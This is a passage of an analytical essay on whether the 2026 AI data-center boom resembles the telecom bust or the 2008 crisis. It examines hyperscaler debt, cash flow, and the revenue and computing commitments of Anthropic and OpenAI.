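At the start of December, investors were moving money out of AI and into safer companies. The Dow rose seven days in a row while the Nasdaq 100 fell, according to the German market report *Wall Street Schluss* (2026). On December 4, Nvidia fell 7.81% after a report that it would miss the deadline for its quarterly filing. The day before, senators had questioned its chief executive about chips suspected of reaching China.

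The Wall Street Journal also reported that revenue at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its goal. The company was preparing for a possible stock market listing in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). CoreWeave, which buys AI chips and rents them out, was down 11.8% by early afternoon while most American shares were rising, according to AP's *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026). Interest rates cannot explain the fall, because Treasury yields went down that day.

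Market reports attributed these falls to revenue, politics and Nvidia's troubles, and did not mention a missed payment or a failed bond sale. The Bank of England likewise links the autumn's volatility to repeated swings in what investors expected AI companies to earn. So from August to early December the market behaved more as the valuation camp would predict than as Authers would, with investors revising their view of future profits and shareholders taking the losses.

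But the news about OpenAI also mattered to lenders, because AI companies' revenue must eventually pay for the data centers. Shares of Oracle, whose default insurance had alarmed Authers in July, fell that day to their lowest price in more than three years, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026).

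## The case that the telecom bust is the closer precedent

The late 1990s had two booms. Investors bid up internet shares, and telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable long before they had enough customers to use it. Authers and the valuation camp both treat the crash of 2000 mainly as a fall in share prices. But the telecom companies, like today's data-center builders, put borrowed money into physical equipment because they expected huge demand for a new technology.

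### How telecom companies built too much

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened America's local telephone markets to competition, and new companies rushed to build networks. The US Commerce Department declared that internet traffic would soon double every 100 days, according to Fierce Network's *Will data centers follow fiber as the new tech ‘glut’?* At that rate, traffic would grow more than twelvefold in a year and about 2,000-fold in three years. It actually grew about eightfold in three years, roughly doubling each year. A company that planned for even a tenth of the forecast growth would have built far too much capacity.

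Publicly traded telecom service companies raised their yearly capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. Much of the money came from junk bonds. Telecom companies issued about 15% of new American junk bonds in 1997 and close to half by 2000, often with little more than a business plan to show lenders. Worldwide, the industry built up more than $1 trillion of debt, according to the Columbia University economist Noam (2006).

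Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, argue that the episode makes sense only in light of changes in technology and regulation, which made the market's future very hard to forecast. One of those changes, the ability to send many colors of light down the same strand of fiber, made the glut much worse. Sharp (2026), in *The Ghosts of Bubbles Past*, recounts that it raised a strand's capacity from about 2.5 gigabits per second in 1997 to 100 gigabits per second by 2000. If traffic quadruples while companies double the number of strands and each strand carries 40 times as much, capacity rises 80-fold, and a network that was full at the start is now 5% full. In 2002 companies were using only 2.7% of the fiber they had laid.

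Once a cable is in the ground, sending more data through it costs almost nothing. Owners with empty cables therefore cut their prices to win customers, and the new prices covered their running costs but not the interest on their debt.

### Global Crossing, WorldCom and their lenders

Global Crossing, founded in March 1997, went public 18 months later and built a network that reached 27 countries. In 2001 it raised another $1 billion and declared the network "fully funded". It went bankrupt 221 days later, in January 2002. Shareholders got nothing, though Gary Winnick, the founder, had already sold $700 million of stock, according to Sharp.

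WorldCom, a long-distance telephone company, followed in July with about $41 billion of debt. It was the largest bankruptcy in American history at the time. WorldCom had also hidden billions of dollars of costs, so overbuilding was only part of the reason it failed. Its bondholders recovered about 36 cents on the dollar, in new bonds and shares of the reorganized company.

Investors in companies with few customers could do much worse than investors in WorldCom, which had millions of paying customers. The satellite-phone company Iridium had spent around $6 billion on its network when it filed for bankruptcy in August 1999, and the eventual buyers paid $25 million, less than half a cent for each dollar invested, according to the reference site Caslon. McLeodUSA, a phone company once worth more than $5 billion, was in bankruptcy in 2002 and again in 2005.

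Noam writes that the telecom industry lost $4 trillion of share value, cut its capital investment in half, and stabilized only in 2004. Banks also lost money, though no large American bank failed. JPMorgan Chase's profit fell by about 90% in the third quarter of 2002, largely because of bad loans to telecom and cable companies.

The 2001 recession officially lasted eight months, from March to November, while the next one lasted 18 months, from December 2007 to June 2009, according to the dates in the Federal Reserve's *Borrowing by Businesses and Households*. Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt after the 2001 recession had ended, and their failures did not start another.

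### Two crashes combined

In the investor.fm essay that Authers quotes, Katsenelson says he used to compare AI only with the telecom bubble. He now expects a crash that combines the overbuilding of 1999 with the financing of 2008.

His case for overbuilding starts with AI companies having to commit to computing power before they know how much of it they can sell. He quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Amodei said that if he bought enough computing power for $1 trillion of revenue and took in only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. Telecom companies relied on forecasts that were wrong by far more than that 20%. The builders are also paying inflated prices because they are bidding against one another for chips, generators and construction workers. Katsenelson expects cheap Chinese and open-source models to force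 down what the builders can charge, as happened with fiber.

Lower prices might still lead people to use much more AI and so fill the data centers. Something like this happened with the internet, and people still use much of Global Crossing's network today, but the traffic came too late for the company's investors.

Data centers may be able to wait even less time for demand than cables could. About two thirds of the cost of an AI data center goes on computing equipment, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026). The economist Steve Keen says that AI chips stop being competitive after three or four years, according to *AI热潮正在叠加两类风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界. If he is right, about $5.5 billion of equipment on a typical $8.2 billion campus could lose most of its value before demand caught up. Lenders would be left with the building and its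 power supply, which are useful but worth much less than the collateral value lenders may have assumed.

For the 2008 half of his argument, Katsenelson points to special purpose vehicles (SPVs), separate companies that each own one project and borrow against it. He says Wall Street sells stakes in them to pension funds, private investors and insurers, and that regulators struggle to value them. He also cites talks that could lead Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to guarantee about $250 billion of lease and debt financing for an OpenAI campus in Ohio. He describes this as a vendor cosigning a loan because the customer can't afford the product.

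That second example fits the telecom boom at least as well as it fits 2008. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent young phone companies the money to buy their products, and lost much of it when those companies failed. The SPVs are better evidence that the AI boom resembles 2008, but Katsenelson says only that "a large chunk" of the money goes into them. He also admits he has no idea what will happen.

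Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, gave a similar warning in September. He told Business Insider that the next crash would combine the hype and high valuations of the dot-com crash with the risk, seen in the global financial crisis, that losses would spread from shareholders to banks, investment funds and insurers. Gordon's main evidence is that AI companies have run up trillions of dollars of obligations, on and off their balance sheets, and are still borrowing.

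Keen is just as gloomy about AI companies but less so about banks. He estimates that new borrowing now supports spending equal to 4% to 6% of GDP, compared with 15.4% in the third quarter of 2006. He therefore expects companies to go bankrupt piecemeal, without a general collapse of the banks, which is roughly what happened in telecom.

### The Federal Reserve's comparison

The Federal Reserve compared the AI and telecom building booms in its Financial Stability Report of November 13, 2026. The Chinese news agency 财联社 (2026) reports in *美联储重磅报告：“AI热”正推高资产估值* that the Fed measured the cash companies pay for capital expenditure. That measure leaves out data centers that companies rent. The Chinese journalist 樊 (2026) reports in *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值* that the Fed concluded the pace of investment may soon pass that of the 1990s telecom cycle.

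By another measure, it already has. Slok, the Apollo economist, compares each boom's yearly spending with GDP in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (2026). The table's data-center figures cover 2023 to 2027, and the later ones are analysts' forecasts.

| Boom | Highest share of GDP | Rise in share (percentage points) | Fastest rise per year (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom, late 1990s | 1.2% | 0.4 | about 0.15 |
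| Housing, mid-1990s to 2005 | 6.6% | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Data centers, 2023 to 2027 | 3.1% | 2.5 | about 0.85 |

The hyperscalers' spending had reached 1.4% of GDP by 2025, so on Slok's figures it had overtaken telecom spending a year before the Fed said it might soon do so. The Fed may be counting more telecom companies than Slok does, or comparing how quickly spending grew from the start of each boom.

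Van Nieuwerburgh counts other builders' spending as well as the hyperscalers' and projects an average of about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. That would be larger, relative to the economy, than the American booms in canals, railroads, electrification, highways or telecom. But the projection assumes that companies finish 183 gigawatts of data centers by 2032, and forecasts of this kind went wrong in the 1990s. Construction has also picked up earlier in this boom than it did in the telecom boom. The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond found that spending on telecom structures stayed flat until a surge in 1999, whereas data-center construction grew much faster, though from a lower level.

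The Fed also noted, as an important difference, that the hyperscalers' strong cash flow had reduced their need to borrow for a similar level of investment, at least until this year. Many telecom builders were start-ups that depended on lenders, while the hyperscalers had large, profitable businesses before they built their first AI data center. Investment-grade technology companies have issued most of the debt for AI computing, which came to more than $680 billion by October.

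This difference has been shrinking. In December 2025, Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs said a rise in debt like that of the late 1990s was "certainly not the bulk of what's happening today", though he thought that could change, according to Axios' *Tech giants swing from AI darlings to debt doubts* (2025). Less than a year later, a St. Louis Fed paper found that data-center builders' AI investment nearly matched their cash from operations and that they were relying more on debt, as EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026) reports. The chipmakers were still paying for their own expansion, whereas Lucent and Nortel had exposed themselves to their customers' debts. Nvidia would move closer to that position if it gave the guarantees Katsenelson describes.

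### Why the recession of 2001 was mild

The telecom bust complicates Authers' comparison. In the column on Advisor Perspectives, he cites the mild recession after 2000 to show that an equity mania does little harm compared with a credit crash. But telecom companies had borrowed to build their networks, and they defaulted on a huge scale when the value of those networks collapsed. This was a credit bubble too, and it burst in the same few years. Heavy debt and nearly worthless collateral are therefore not enough to cause a crisis like the one in 2008.

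One likely reason the damage stayed limited is that much of the debt was in bonds held by many investors. A bond fund that had put $100 of its customers' $1,000 into WorldCom bonds would lose $64 at 36 cents on the dollar, leaving its customers with $936. The loss couldn't bankrupt the fund, because it owes nobody a fixed sum. A bank with the same assets and $50 of its own capital would be insolvent. In 2008 many of the losses fell on institutions like that bank.

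The Fed also had plenty of room to cut interest rates. It had raised its main rate to 6.5% by May 2000, and in 2001 it cut the rate to 1.75%. Cheaper mortgages kept people buying houses while companies stopped buying telecom equipment. In the summer of 2026 the rate was already down to 3.5% to 3.75%, and some of the Fed's policymakers wanted to raise it. If an AI slump came while inflation was still a worry, the Fed might not be able to respond as it did in 2001.

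Authers' best reply, though, is that the sums are much larger this time. Telecom spending peaked at 1.2% of GDP, so halving it would remove about 0.6 percentage points of demand. Halving data-center spending, at 3.1% of GDP, would remove more than 1.5 points. Home building fell by 3.2 points, from 6.2% of GDP in early 2006 to 3.0% at the end of 2008. By this rough measure, an AI slump would do more harm than the telecom bust and less than the housing bust. American output would fall somewhat less than demand, since many of the chips come from abroad and a fall in imports doesn't reduce GDP.

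Slok thinks the fall in home building made the 2008 recession severe. Katsenelson and Authers blame the collapse of the securities tied to housing. If Slok is right, a sudden stop in data-center construction could cause a bad recession even if every lender got its money back. If Katsenelson is right, the size of the boom matters less than who holds the debt. Both causes probably contributed in 2008, so it is hard to tell from that crisis how much harm either would do alone.

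The holders of the debt may also be different now. High-yield bond funds still hold some of the riskier debt, as they did in the telecom boom, but so do life insurers and private lending funds, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-center developers and the firms that finance and power them. Much of that is presumably in loans to strong borrowers, so the total doesn't measure likely losses, but it does show that the banks are closely involved.

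Van Nieuwerburgh adds that when a hyperscaler rents a data center from an SPV, the SPV can borrow a large share of the building's cost while the hyperscaler's reported debt stays low. The SPV's lenders rely on a much better customer than Global Crossing's lenders did, provided that the hyperscaler has promised to pay rent for as long as the debt lasts.

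## The case that the companies can afford the debt

Alphabet would still take in more than $60 billion a quarter from Google Search and related services if all its new data centers sat empty, whereas Global Crossing could repay its lenders only from what its new cables earned. Many bond investors therefore see the AI boom as heavy spending by solvent companies, which may waste their shareholders' money but will repay what they borrow.

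*Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) gives some of the best figures for this view. Matt Brill, who heads North American investment-grade credit at the fund manager Invesco, calculates that the hyperscalers' debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their yearly EBITDA has risen by $323 billion. EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization) is roughly what a company earns from its business before paying interest and tax and allowing for wear on its buildings and equipment. Larkfield's EBITDA is $10 million.

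If business merely held steady, the companies would earn the extra $323 billion every year. They could repay the $365 billion of new debt in less than 14 months if they put all of those earnings toward it. In practice, they spend all of it and more on further construction. Brill expects their combined free cash flow to fall to about minus $200 billion in 2027 and to turn positive by 2029, with EBITDA growing 30% a year from 2026 to 2029.

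Invesco manages funds that may hold these companies' bonds, so Brill has a reason to want other investors to stay confident. But he is also holding back cash to buy more bonds if prices fall, so he could gain from bad news too.

### Debt, earnings and interest

Lenders often start with two ratios. The debt-to-earnings ratio is a company's debt divided by its yearly EBITDA. Larkfield owes $20 million and has EBITDA of $10 million, so its ratio is 2. Interest cover is yearly earnings divided by yearly interest. Larkfield pays $1.1 million in interest, so its cover is about 9, and its earnings could fall by almost 90% and still cover the interest. If a company pays the same rate on all its debt, its interest cover is 1 ÷ (debt-to-earnings ratio × interest rate). For Larkfield, that is 1 ÷ (2 × 0.055), or 9.1.

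In late 2025, the research firm CreditSights published debt-to-earnings ratios for the hyperscalers, counting leases as debt. The table adds the bonds that Brill says three of them have sold in 2026. It assumes no earnings growth since late 2025 and 5% interest on everything they owe.

| | Yearly EBITDA, late 2025 | Debt-to-earnings, late 2025 | Bonds sold in 2026 | Debt-to-earnings with new bonds | Interest cover |
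|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $167 billion | 0.4 | $80 billion | 0.9 | 23 |
| Amazon | $162 billion | 1.0 | $99 billion | 1.6 | 12 |
| Oracle | $30 billion | 4.1 | $25 billion | 4.9 | 4 |

These estimates are rough and probably too gloomy, because earnings have grown. In August the rating agency KBRA (2026) found that six of seven large AI companies had ratios below 1.5, although it warned that their commitments to future spending were growing fast. *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt* (Ma, 2026) reports that Federal Reserve economists also thought most technology companies owed little enough to borrow more. The Fed has no bonds to sell, so its staff's opinion is more independent than Brill's, but they gave it in January, before most of this year's borrowing.

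Oracle is the exception. S&P Global Ratings expects its ratio to be around 4.5 in the fiscal year that ends in May 2027, according to PPC Land. That is above the limit of 4 that S&P had set for Oracle's old credit rating, which S&P has cut. With an interest cover of 4, Oracle could lose three quarters of its EBITDA and still pay its interest, but S&P also expects it to spend nearly $42 billion more than it takes in that fiscal year. Oracle therefore depends on continued lending as well as on its ability to pay the interest on its existing debt.

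Alphabet can also raise money by selling new shares, as it did in June, when it sold $84.8 billion of them (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). An 11% fall in its shares in late trading on October 28 cut its market value by more than $280 billion, which implies that it was still worth over $2 trillion. It could probably pay off all its bonds by selling new shares worth less than a tenth of that.

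### The cost of replacing chips

EBITDA makes a company look richer than it is if its equipment wears out quickly. Suppose Larkfield's halls contain $20 million of chips. If the chips last five years, Larkfield must set aside $4 million a year to replace them. That leaves $6 million of its $10 million EBITDA, and its interest cover falls from 9 to 5.5. If the chips last only three years, it has $3.3 million left and its cover falls to 3.

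The same problem could use up much of the growth that Brill describes. The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells* (2026) reports that S&P expects the five largest hyperscalers to spend about $750 billion on capex in 2026. If two thirds of that goes to computing equipment, as Van Nieuwerburgh estimates for a typical AI data center, and the equipment lasts five years, then replacing what they buy in 2026 will cost $100 billion a year. That is nearly a third of the $323 billion, and the companies will probably buy more in 2027.

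Brill's side has two replies. The first is that a company can choose not to replace its chips. If customers leave, it doesn't need new ones and can pay its lenders instead. This is true, although the company would also lose those customers' revenue.

The other reply is that the strongest companies still look safe after depreciation. Operating income is profit after depreciation but before interest and tax, and Alphabet's rose 30% to $40.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would be $162 billion a year, or about 22 times the interest assumed in the table. Depreciation will rise as the newest data centers open, but it would have to rise enormously before Alphabet struggled to pay its interest.

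### How much growth the forecasts require

Earnings that grow 30% a year more than double in three years. To see the effect of slower growth, suppose the hyperscalers' combined EBITDA is $800 billion in 2026, which is about right, and that Brill's forecast has them borrowing $300 billion in 2027 and 2028 to cover their cash shortfalls. Suppose also that if earnings grow more slowly than he expects, the companies borrow the difference instead of cutting their spending. The results below leave out tax and the interest on the extra debt.

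| Yearly growth in EBITDA | EBITDA in 2029 | New debt, 2027 to 2029 | New debt ÷ EBITDA in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $1.76 trillion | $0.3 trillion | 0.2 |
| 20% | $1.38 trillion | about $0.95 trillion | 0.7 |
| 0% | $0.8 trillion | about $2.05 trillion | 2.6 |

The companies already owe roughly one year's earnings. With growth of 20%, they would still be in good shape. With no growth, the group's debt-to-earnings ratio would be about 3.5, not far below Oracle's today. The case for their solvency therefore holds even if growth is quite disappointing, but not if it stops for a long time while the companies keep building.

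They might cut back in that case, but so far they have spent more. In December 2025 Bank of America forecast that the hyperscalers' capex would reach $632 billion by 2029 (Fortune, 2025). They are on course to pass that in 2026, three years early. Alphabet alone expects to spend $200 billion this year and $300 billion next year.

S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) makes a forecast similar to Brill's. The agency expects negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 at all six companies it covers, including SpaceX, and no recovery until 2029. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because spending growth slows at about the same time in both forecasts. S&P's models generally assume that revenue growth will speed up and capex growth will slow in 2028, and neither has happened yet.

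### Revenue and orders in late 2026

Before 2008 some people bought houses only to resell them. Luci Ellis, chief economist of the Australian bank Westpac, points out in the bank's *AI-carus* (2026) that nobody builds a data center for a quick profit on resale. The builders expect to earn money by selling computing power. Ellis therefore thinks it matters more whether the revenue will justify the cost, and she worries that companies racing to build "god-like intelligence" have stopped asking whether it will.

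Revenue at Google's cloud business rose 103% in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and operating income rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The business kept about 36 cents of each dollar of sales as operating profit, up from about 24 cents a year earlier. This wider margin suggests that cloud companies have not yet had to cut their prices as the telecom companies did.

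Search grew by 12%, down from 19% in the first quarter, and some investors fear that AI will take its users. That would weaken the argument for Alphabet's solvency, which relies on income from search. But the risk of losing search users partly offsets the risk that Google's data centers will stand empty, since people will abandon search for AI only if they use a great deal of AI. This would not help Google if they switched to a rival's AI running in a rival's data centers.

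The cloud companies also have large backlogs of signed orders that they have not yet delivered. Alphabet's total backlog was $567.7 billion at the end of September (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*), which is more than four years of cloud revenue at the current rate.

However, much of the industry's backlog comes from two customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and their orders are worth only as much as they can pay. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog. Anthropic has promised at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI division, according to the prospectus for its stock market listing (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

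Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year before, and $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone (Dina, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*, 2026). By the end of October, its revenue was running at about $81 billion a year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). For every dollar it spent on computing, it earned less than 70 cents in late 2025 and just over two dollars by the second quarter of 2026 (Tully, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026).

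OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. But Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that the company's adjusted losses also grew and that it is still far from making a profit. After that quarter, its sales stopped growing for two months.

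Anthropic's customers have also promised it far less than it has promised its suppliers. About 80% of its revenue comes from businesses that pay according to how much they use, and many of them can leave with little or no notice. In June it had only about $10.8 billion of signed orders. Someone who lends to Amazon because of its backlog is therefore relying indirectly on thousands of companies that have made no long-term commitment to use AI.

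### Customers funded by their suppliers

Some AI companies buy computing power from their own investors, which critics call circular financing. Suppose Larkfield invests $5 million in a start-up, which spends all of it on renting Larkfield's servers. Serving the start-up costs Larkfield $1 million, which it borrows. Larkfield now has $1 million less than if it had done nothing, but its EBITDA has risen from $10 million to $14 million, because accountants treat the $5 million as an investment rather than a running cost. Its debt-to-earnings ratio has improved from 2 to 1.5. If the start-up later fails, Larkfield loses both a customer and its investment.

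Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026), and all four sell computing power or chips. S&P has warned that similar ties among OpenAI, Nvidia, CoreWeave, Microsoft and Oracle could create artificial demand, Monitor Daily reports. A $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake, makes up only 3% of Alphabet's backlog.

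The problem is less serious for a developer whose outside customers pay it enough to cover its computing. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's customers paid it $16.3 billion, and it spent about $12.1 billion on computing, four fifths of it for research on future models. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash, so it didn't need investors' money to pay its suppliers. OpenAI's losses suggest that it still needs investors' money to do so, which makes its orders weaker support for a supplier's debts.

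### Amodei's remark about bankruptcy

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the best-known warning about buying too much computing power in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on February 13, 2026. Patel asked why Anthropic was not buying far more, given how soon Amodei expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners. Amodei replied that developers must order data centers a year or two before they use them, and that he was much more confident in the technology than in how quickly customers would pay for it.

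Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. At that pace it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Amodei said he could order $1 trillion a year of computing on that assumption, but that the company would go bankrupt if the growth came a year late or revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold.

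Amodei was explaining why Anthropic had not made such a bet. He said it had bought enough computing to profit if demand was strong, and that things would have to go "pretty badly" for it to get into financial trouble. In a simplified example he gave Patel, a safer developer pays $100 billion a year for computing, uses half of it to train new models and earns $150 billion in revenue from the other half, for a profit of $50 billion. Its revenue could fall a third short of the forecast before it lost money. Amodei was less confident about some rivals, who he thought had not "written down the spreadsheet".

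Strong demand has so far raised Anthropic's revenue faster than tenfold a year. At that rate, revenue would have grown from $10 billion to about $68 billion by the end of October, but it reached $81 billion. Its obligations have also grown, to $900.9 billion in contracts that run as late as 2045. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. That is about $117 billion a year after the first year. Anthropic's revenue must therefore rise by about 45% from its October level just to pay for computing, before it pays its staff. A company that has grown so fast may find this easy, and it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments at midyear. But it has taken on much more risk than if it could buy computing power a little at a time, as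 its customers buy its models.

OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). A shortfall of that size ruins the developer in the example that Katsenelson quotes, but OpenAI would be in comparable trouble only if it had bought as much computing as it could afford by meeting its projections.

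Even if a developer went bankrupt, its suppliers might not. If Alphabet lost all the profit from its cloud business, which is far more than one customer could account for, it would still have operating income of about $118 billion a year, or 16 times the interest assumed above. Oracle is more vulnerable because its EBITDA in late 2025 was less than a fifth of Alphabet's, and OpenAI is one of its largest customers.

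## Whether AI spending has outrun the companies' cash

By the autumn of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta were each spending more cash than their businesses brought in. Bondholders take reassurance from ratios that compare debt with earnings, but the companies have to pay builders, chipmakers and lenders in cash.

### Why Authers watches cash flow

In the column on Advisor Perspectives, Authers writes that investors now treat cash flows as "arguably even more important than profits". He sees this as a sign that they have begun to think more like lenders, who must be paid on set dates, and less like the patient shareholders of 1999. He calls the fall in Alphabet's shares after a strong profit report "very much behavior from 2008 rather than 1999".

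But shareholders also care about cash because companies use it to pay dividends and buy back shares. Alphabet bought back no shares in the third quarter of 2026, though it had done so a year earlier, as Rijo notes in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). An investor might have sold for that reason without ever thinking about default. Authers comes close to this explanation when he writes that money Meta might once have shared with investors was going into data centers. A fall in share prices after a bad cash flow figure is therefore weaker evidence that investors fear default than he suggests.

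### The two examples from July

Authers' figure of $6 billion for Alphabet's cash burn is right. The Irish Times' *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss* (2026) puts the second-quarter burn at $5.9 billion, and Alphabet's own accounts are consistent with that. The company spent $44.9 billion on capex in the quarter, so its operations must have brought in about $39 billion. In the first quarter, its operations brought in about $10 billion more than it spent on capex, so over the first half of the year they covered capex with about $4 billion to spare.

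Alphabet's shares fell 6.9% after the July results, or 5.7% after allowing for the market's fall, according to the automated analysis in FN2's *Earnings Intelligence*. The company had also raised its forecast for 2026 capex from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion. Kataria (2026), in *Alphabet postQ*, links the fall in the shares to both the cash flow and the new forecast.

Authers describes these results as far ahead of expectations, but much of the surprise came from a paper gain. Revenue of $119.8 billion beat analysts' forecasts by only 2.2%. Profit per share was more than three times their forecasts, mainly because Alphabet recorded a $99 billion gain on its stakes in companies such as SpaceX and Anthropic (凤凰网科技, a Chinese technology site, *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报*, 2026). Accounting rules count a rise in the value of such stakes as profit even if the owner sells nothing. In the third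 quarter Alphabet recorded an $8.7 billion loss on its stakes. Amazon's second-quarter profit of $62.6 billion also included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly on its investments in Anthropic, according to Amazon (2026). Investors were sensible to look past these gains to the cash, regardless of which earlier bubble they had in mind.

Authers' other example is Meta. Its free cash flow fell 90% but stayed slightly above zero, so its business could still just pay for its construction. Its shares fell 4%, but it had also raised the bottom of its spending forecast, so it is hard to say how much of either company's share price fall was due to cash already spent and how much to spending still to come.

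### How profit and cash diverge

Suppose a cloud company buys chips for 100 and expects them to last five years. It pays the 100 at once but records an expense of only 20 a year. The chips cost the chipmaker 40 to produce, so the chipmaker records a profit of 60. In the first year, the two companies together report a profit of 40 (60 − 20), even if no customer has paid for computing yet. But their combined cash flow is minus 40, because the cloud company has paid out 100 and the chipmaker has kept 60 after its costs.

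Over the next four years the cloud company records the remaining 80 of expense, which brings the pair's combined five-year result to minus 40 in both profit and cash. For the pair to break even, customers must pay at least 40 plus the cost of running the chips.

Profits can look good for longer if the purchases keep growing. In the next table, the cloud company doubles its purchases twice and then stops buying, still without any revenue from customers.

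| Year | Chips bought | Chipmaker's profit | Cloud company's expense | Combined profit | Combined cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 20 | +40 | −40 |
| 2 | 200 | 120 | 60 | +60 | −80 |
| 3 | 400 | 240 | 140 | +100 | −160 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 140 | −140 | 0 |

Combined profit rises for three years while the companies burn cash faster and faster. When the buying stops, the cash drain ends at once and the profit becomes a loss. An investor who watched only profits would see no trouble until the fourth year. Something similar can happen in the Magnificent Seven, which include large buyers of AI chips and Nvidia, the largest seller.

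Real cloud companies have paying customers, but their accounts show the same delay. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet bought $51.4 billion of property and equipment and recorded depreciation of $8.4 billion. The $43 billion difference will reduce its profits in later years.

### Cash flow in the third quarter

The table gives cash flows for July to September 2026.

| | Cash from operations | Capex | Free cash flow | Capex per dollar of operating cash |
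|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $1.21 |
| Amazon | about $42.4 billion | $77.3 billion | about −$34.9 billion | $1.82 |
| Meta | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $1.06 |

In these three months, the three companies together spent about $46 billion more than the cash their operations brought in.

Alphabet's free cash flow had been positive a year earlier, at $24.5 billion. About four fifths of the fall came from higher capex, which more than doubled. The rest came from a 13% drop in cash from operations, even though operating income had risen. Rijo traces this drop mainly to working capital, money tied up in things like unsold goods and customers' unpaid bills. Alphabet's stock of unsold goods grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September, probably because Google now sells complete systems built around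 its own AI chips. Alphabet should get that cash back when it sells the goods. Its cash from operations grew by 13% over the first nine months of the year, so the business was healthier than the third quarter alone suggests.

Even so, the next quarter will probably be worse. To meet its spending forecast for 2026, Alphabet must spend another $63 billion to $73 billion by the end of December. If its operations bring in as much cash as they did in the third quarter, its spending will exceed that cash by $21 billion to $31 billion.

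Amazon (2026) reports free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion over 12 months. Its 12-month cash from operations rose by $6.9 billion between June and September, so the third quarter brought in $6.9 billion more than the same quarter of 2025. That quarter brought in about $35.5 billion, so the latest one brought in about $42.4 billion, which matches the size of the 12-month shortfall by coincidence. Jadeja (2026), in *Amazon Just Delivered a Record-Breaking Quarter*, puts third-quarter capex at $77.3 billion. The Chinese journalist 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, gives $75.9 billion, perhaps because Amazon often subtracts the money it gets from equipment sales and incentives. With either figure, most of the 12-month shortfall arose in the last three months.

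Meta's capex includes repayments on finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases on credit. Without these repayments, its shortfall would be smaller. A year earlier, Meta had positive free cash flow of $10.6 billion, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). The company also recorded a $9.9 billion charge for a legal settlement over teenagers' mental health, which helped cut its operating income to $13.0 billion (Meta, 2026). Such a charge reduces profit when the company records it and cash when the company pays.

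财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026) reports that Microsoft, unlike the other hyperscalers, was still spending less than it took in. Its capex was $45.2 billion, but that figure includes leased equipment Microsoft has not yet paid for, so subtracting it from operating cash flow would not give free cash flow. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results show operating income of $45.9 billion and $10.2 billion returned to shareholders through dividends and share repurchases.

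Oracle's financial year ends in May, so its quarters do not match the other companies'. It plans capex of $90 billion to $95 billion for the year, as the Russian site ServerNews reports in *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026). S&P forecasts that Oracle will spend nearly $42 billion more than it takes in, which is close to the $40 billion the company set out to raise from investors this year. Amazon's shortfall is larger in dollars, but Oracle is a much smaller company, and its shortfall is more than a year of its late-2025 EBITDA.

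### How shareholders reacted in October

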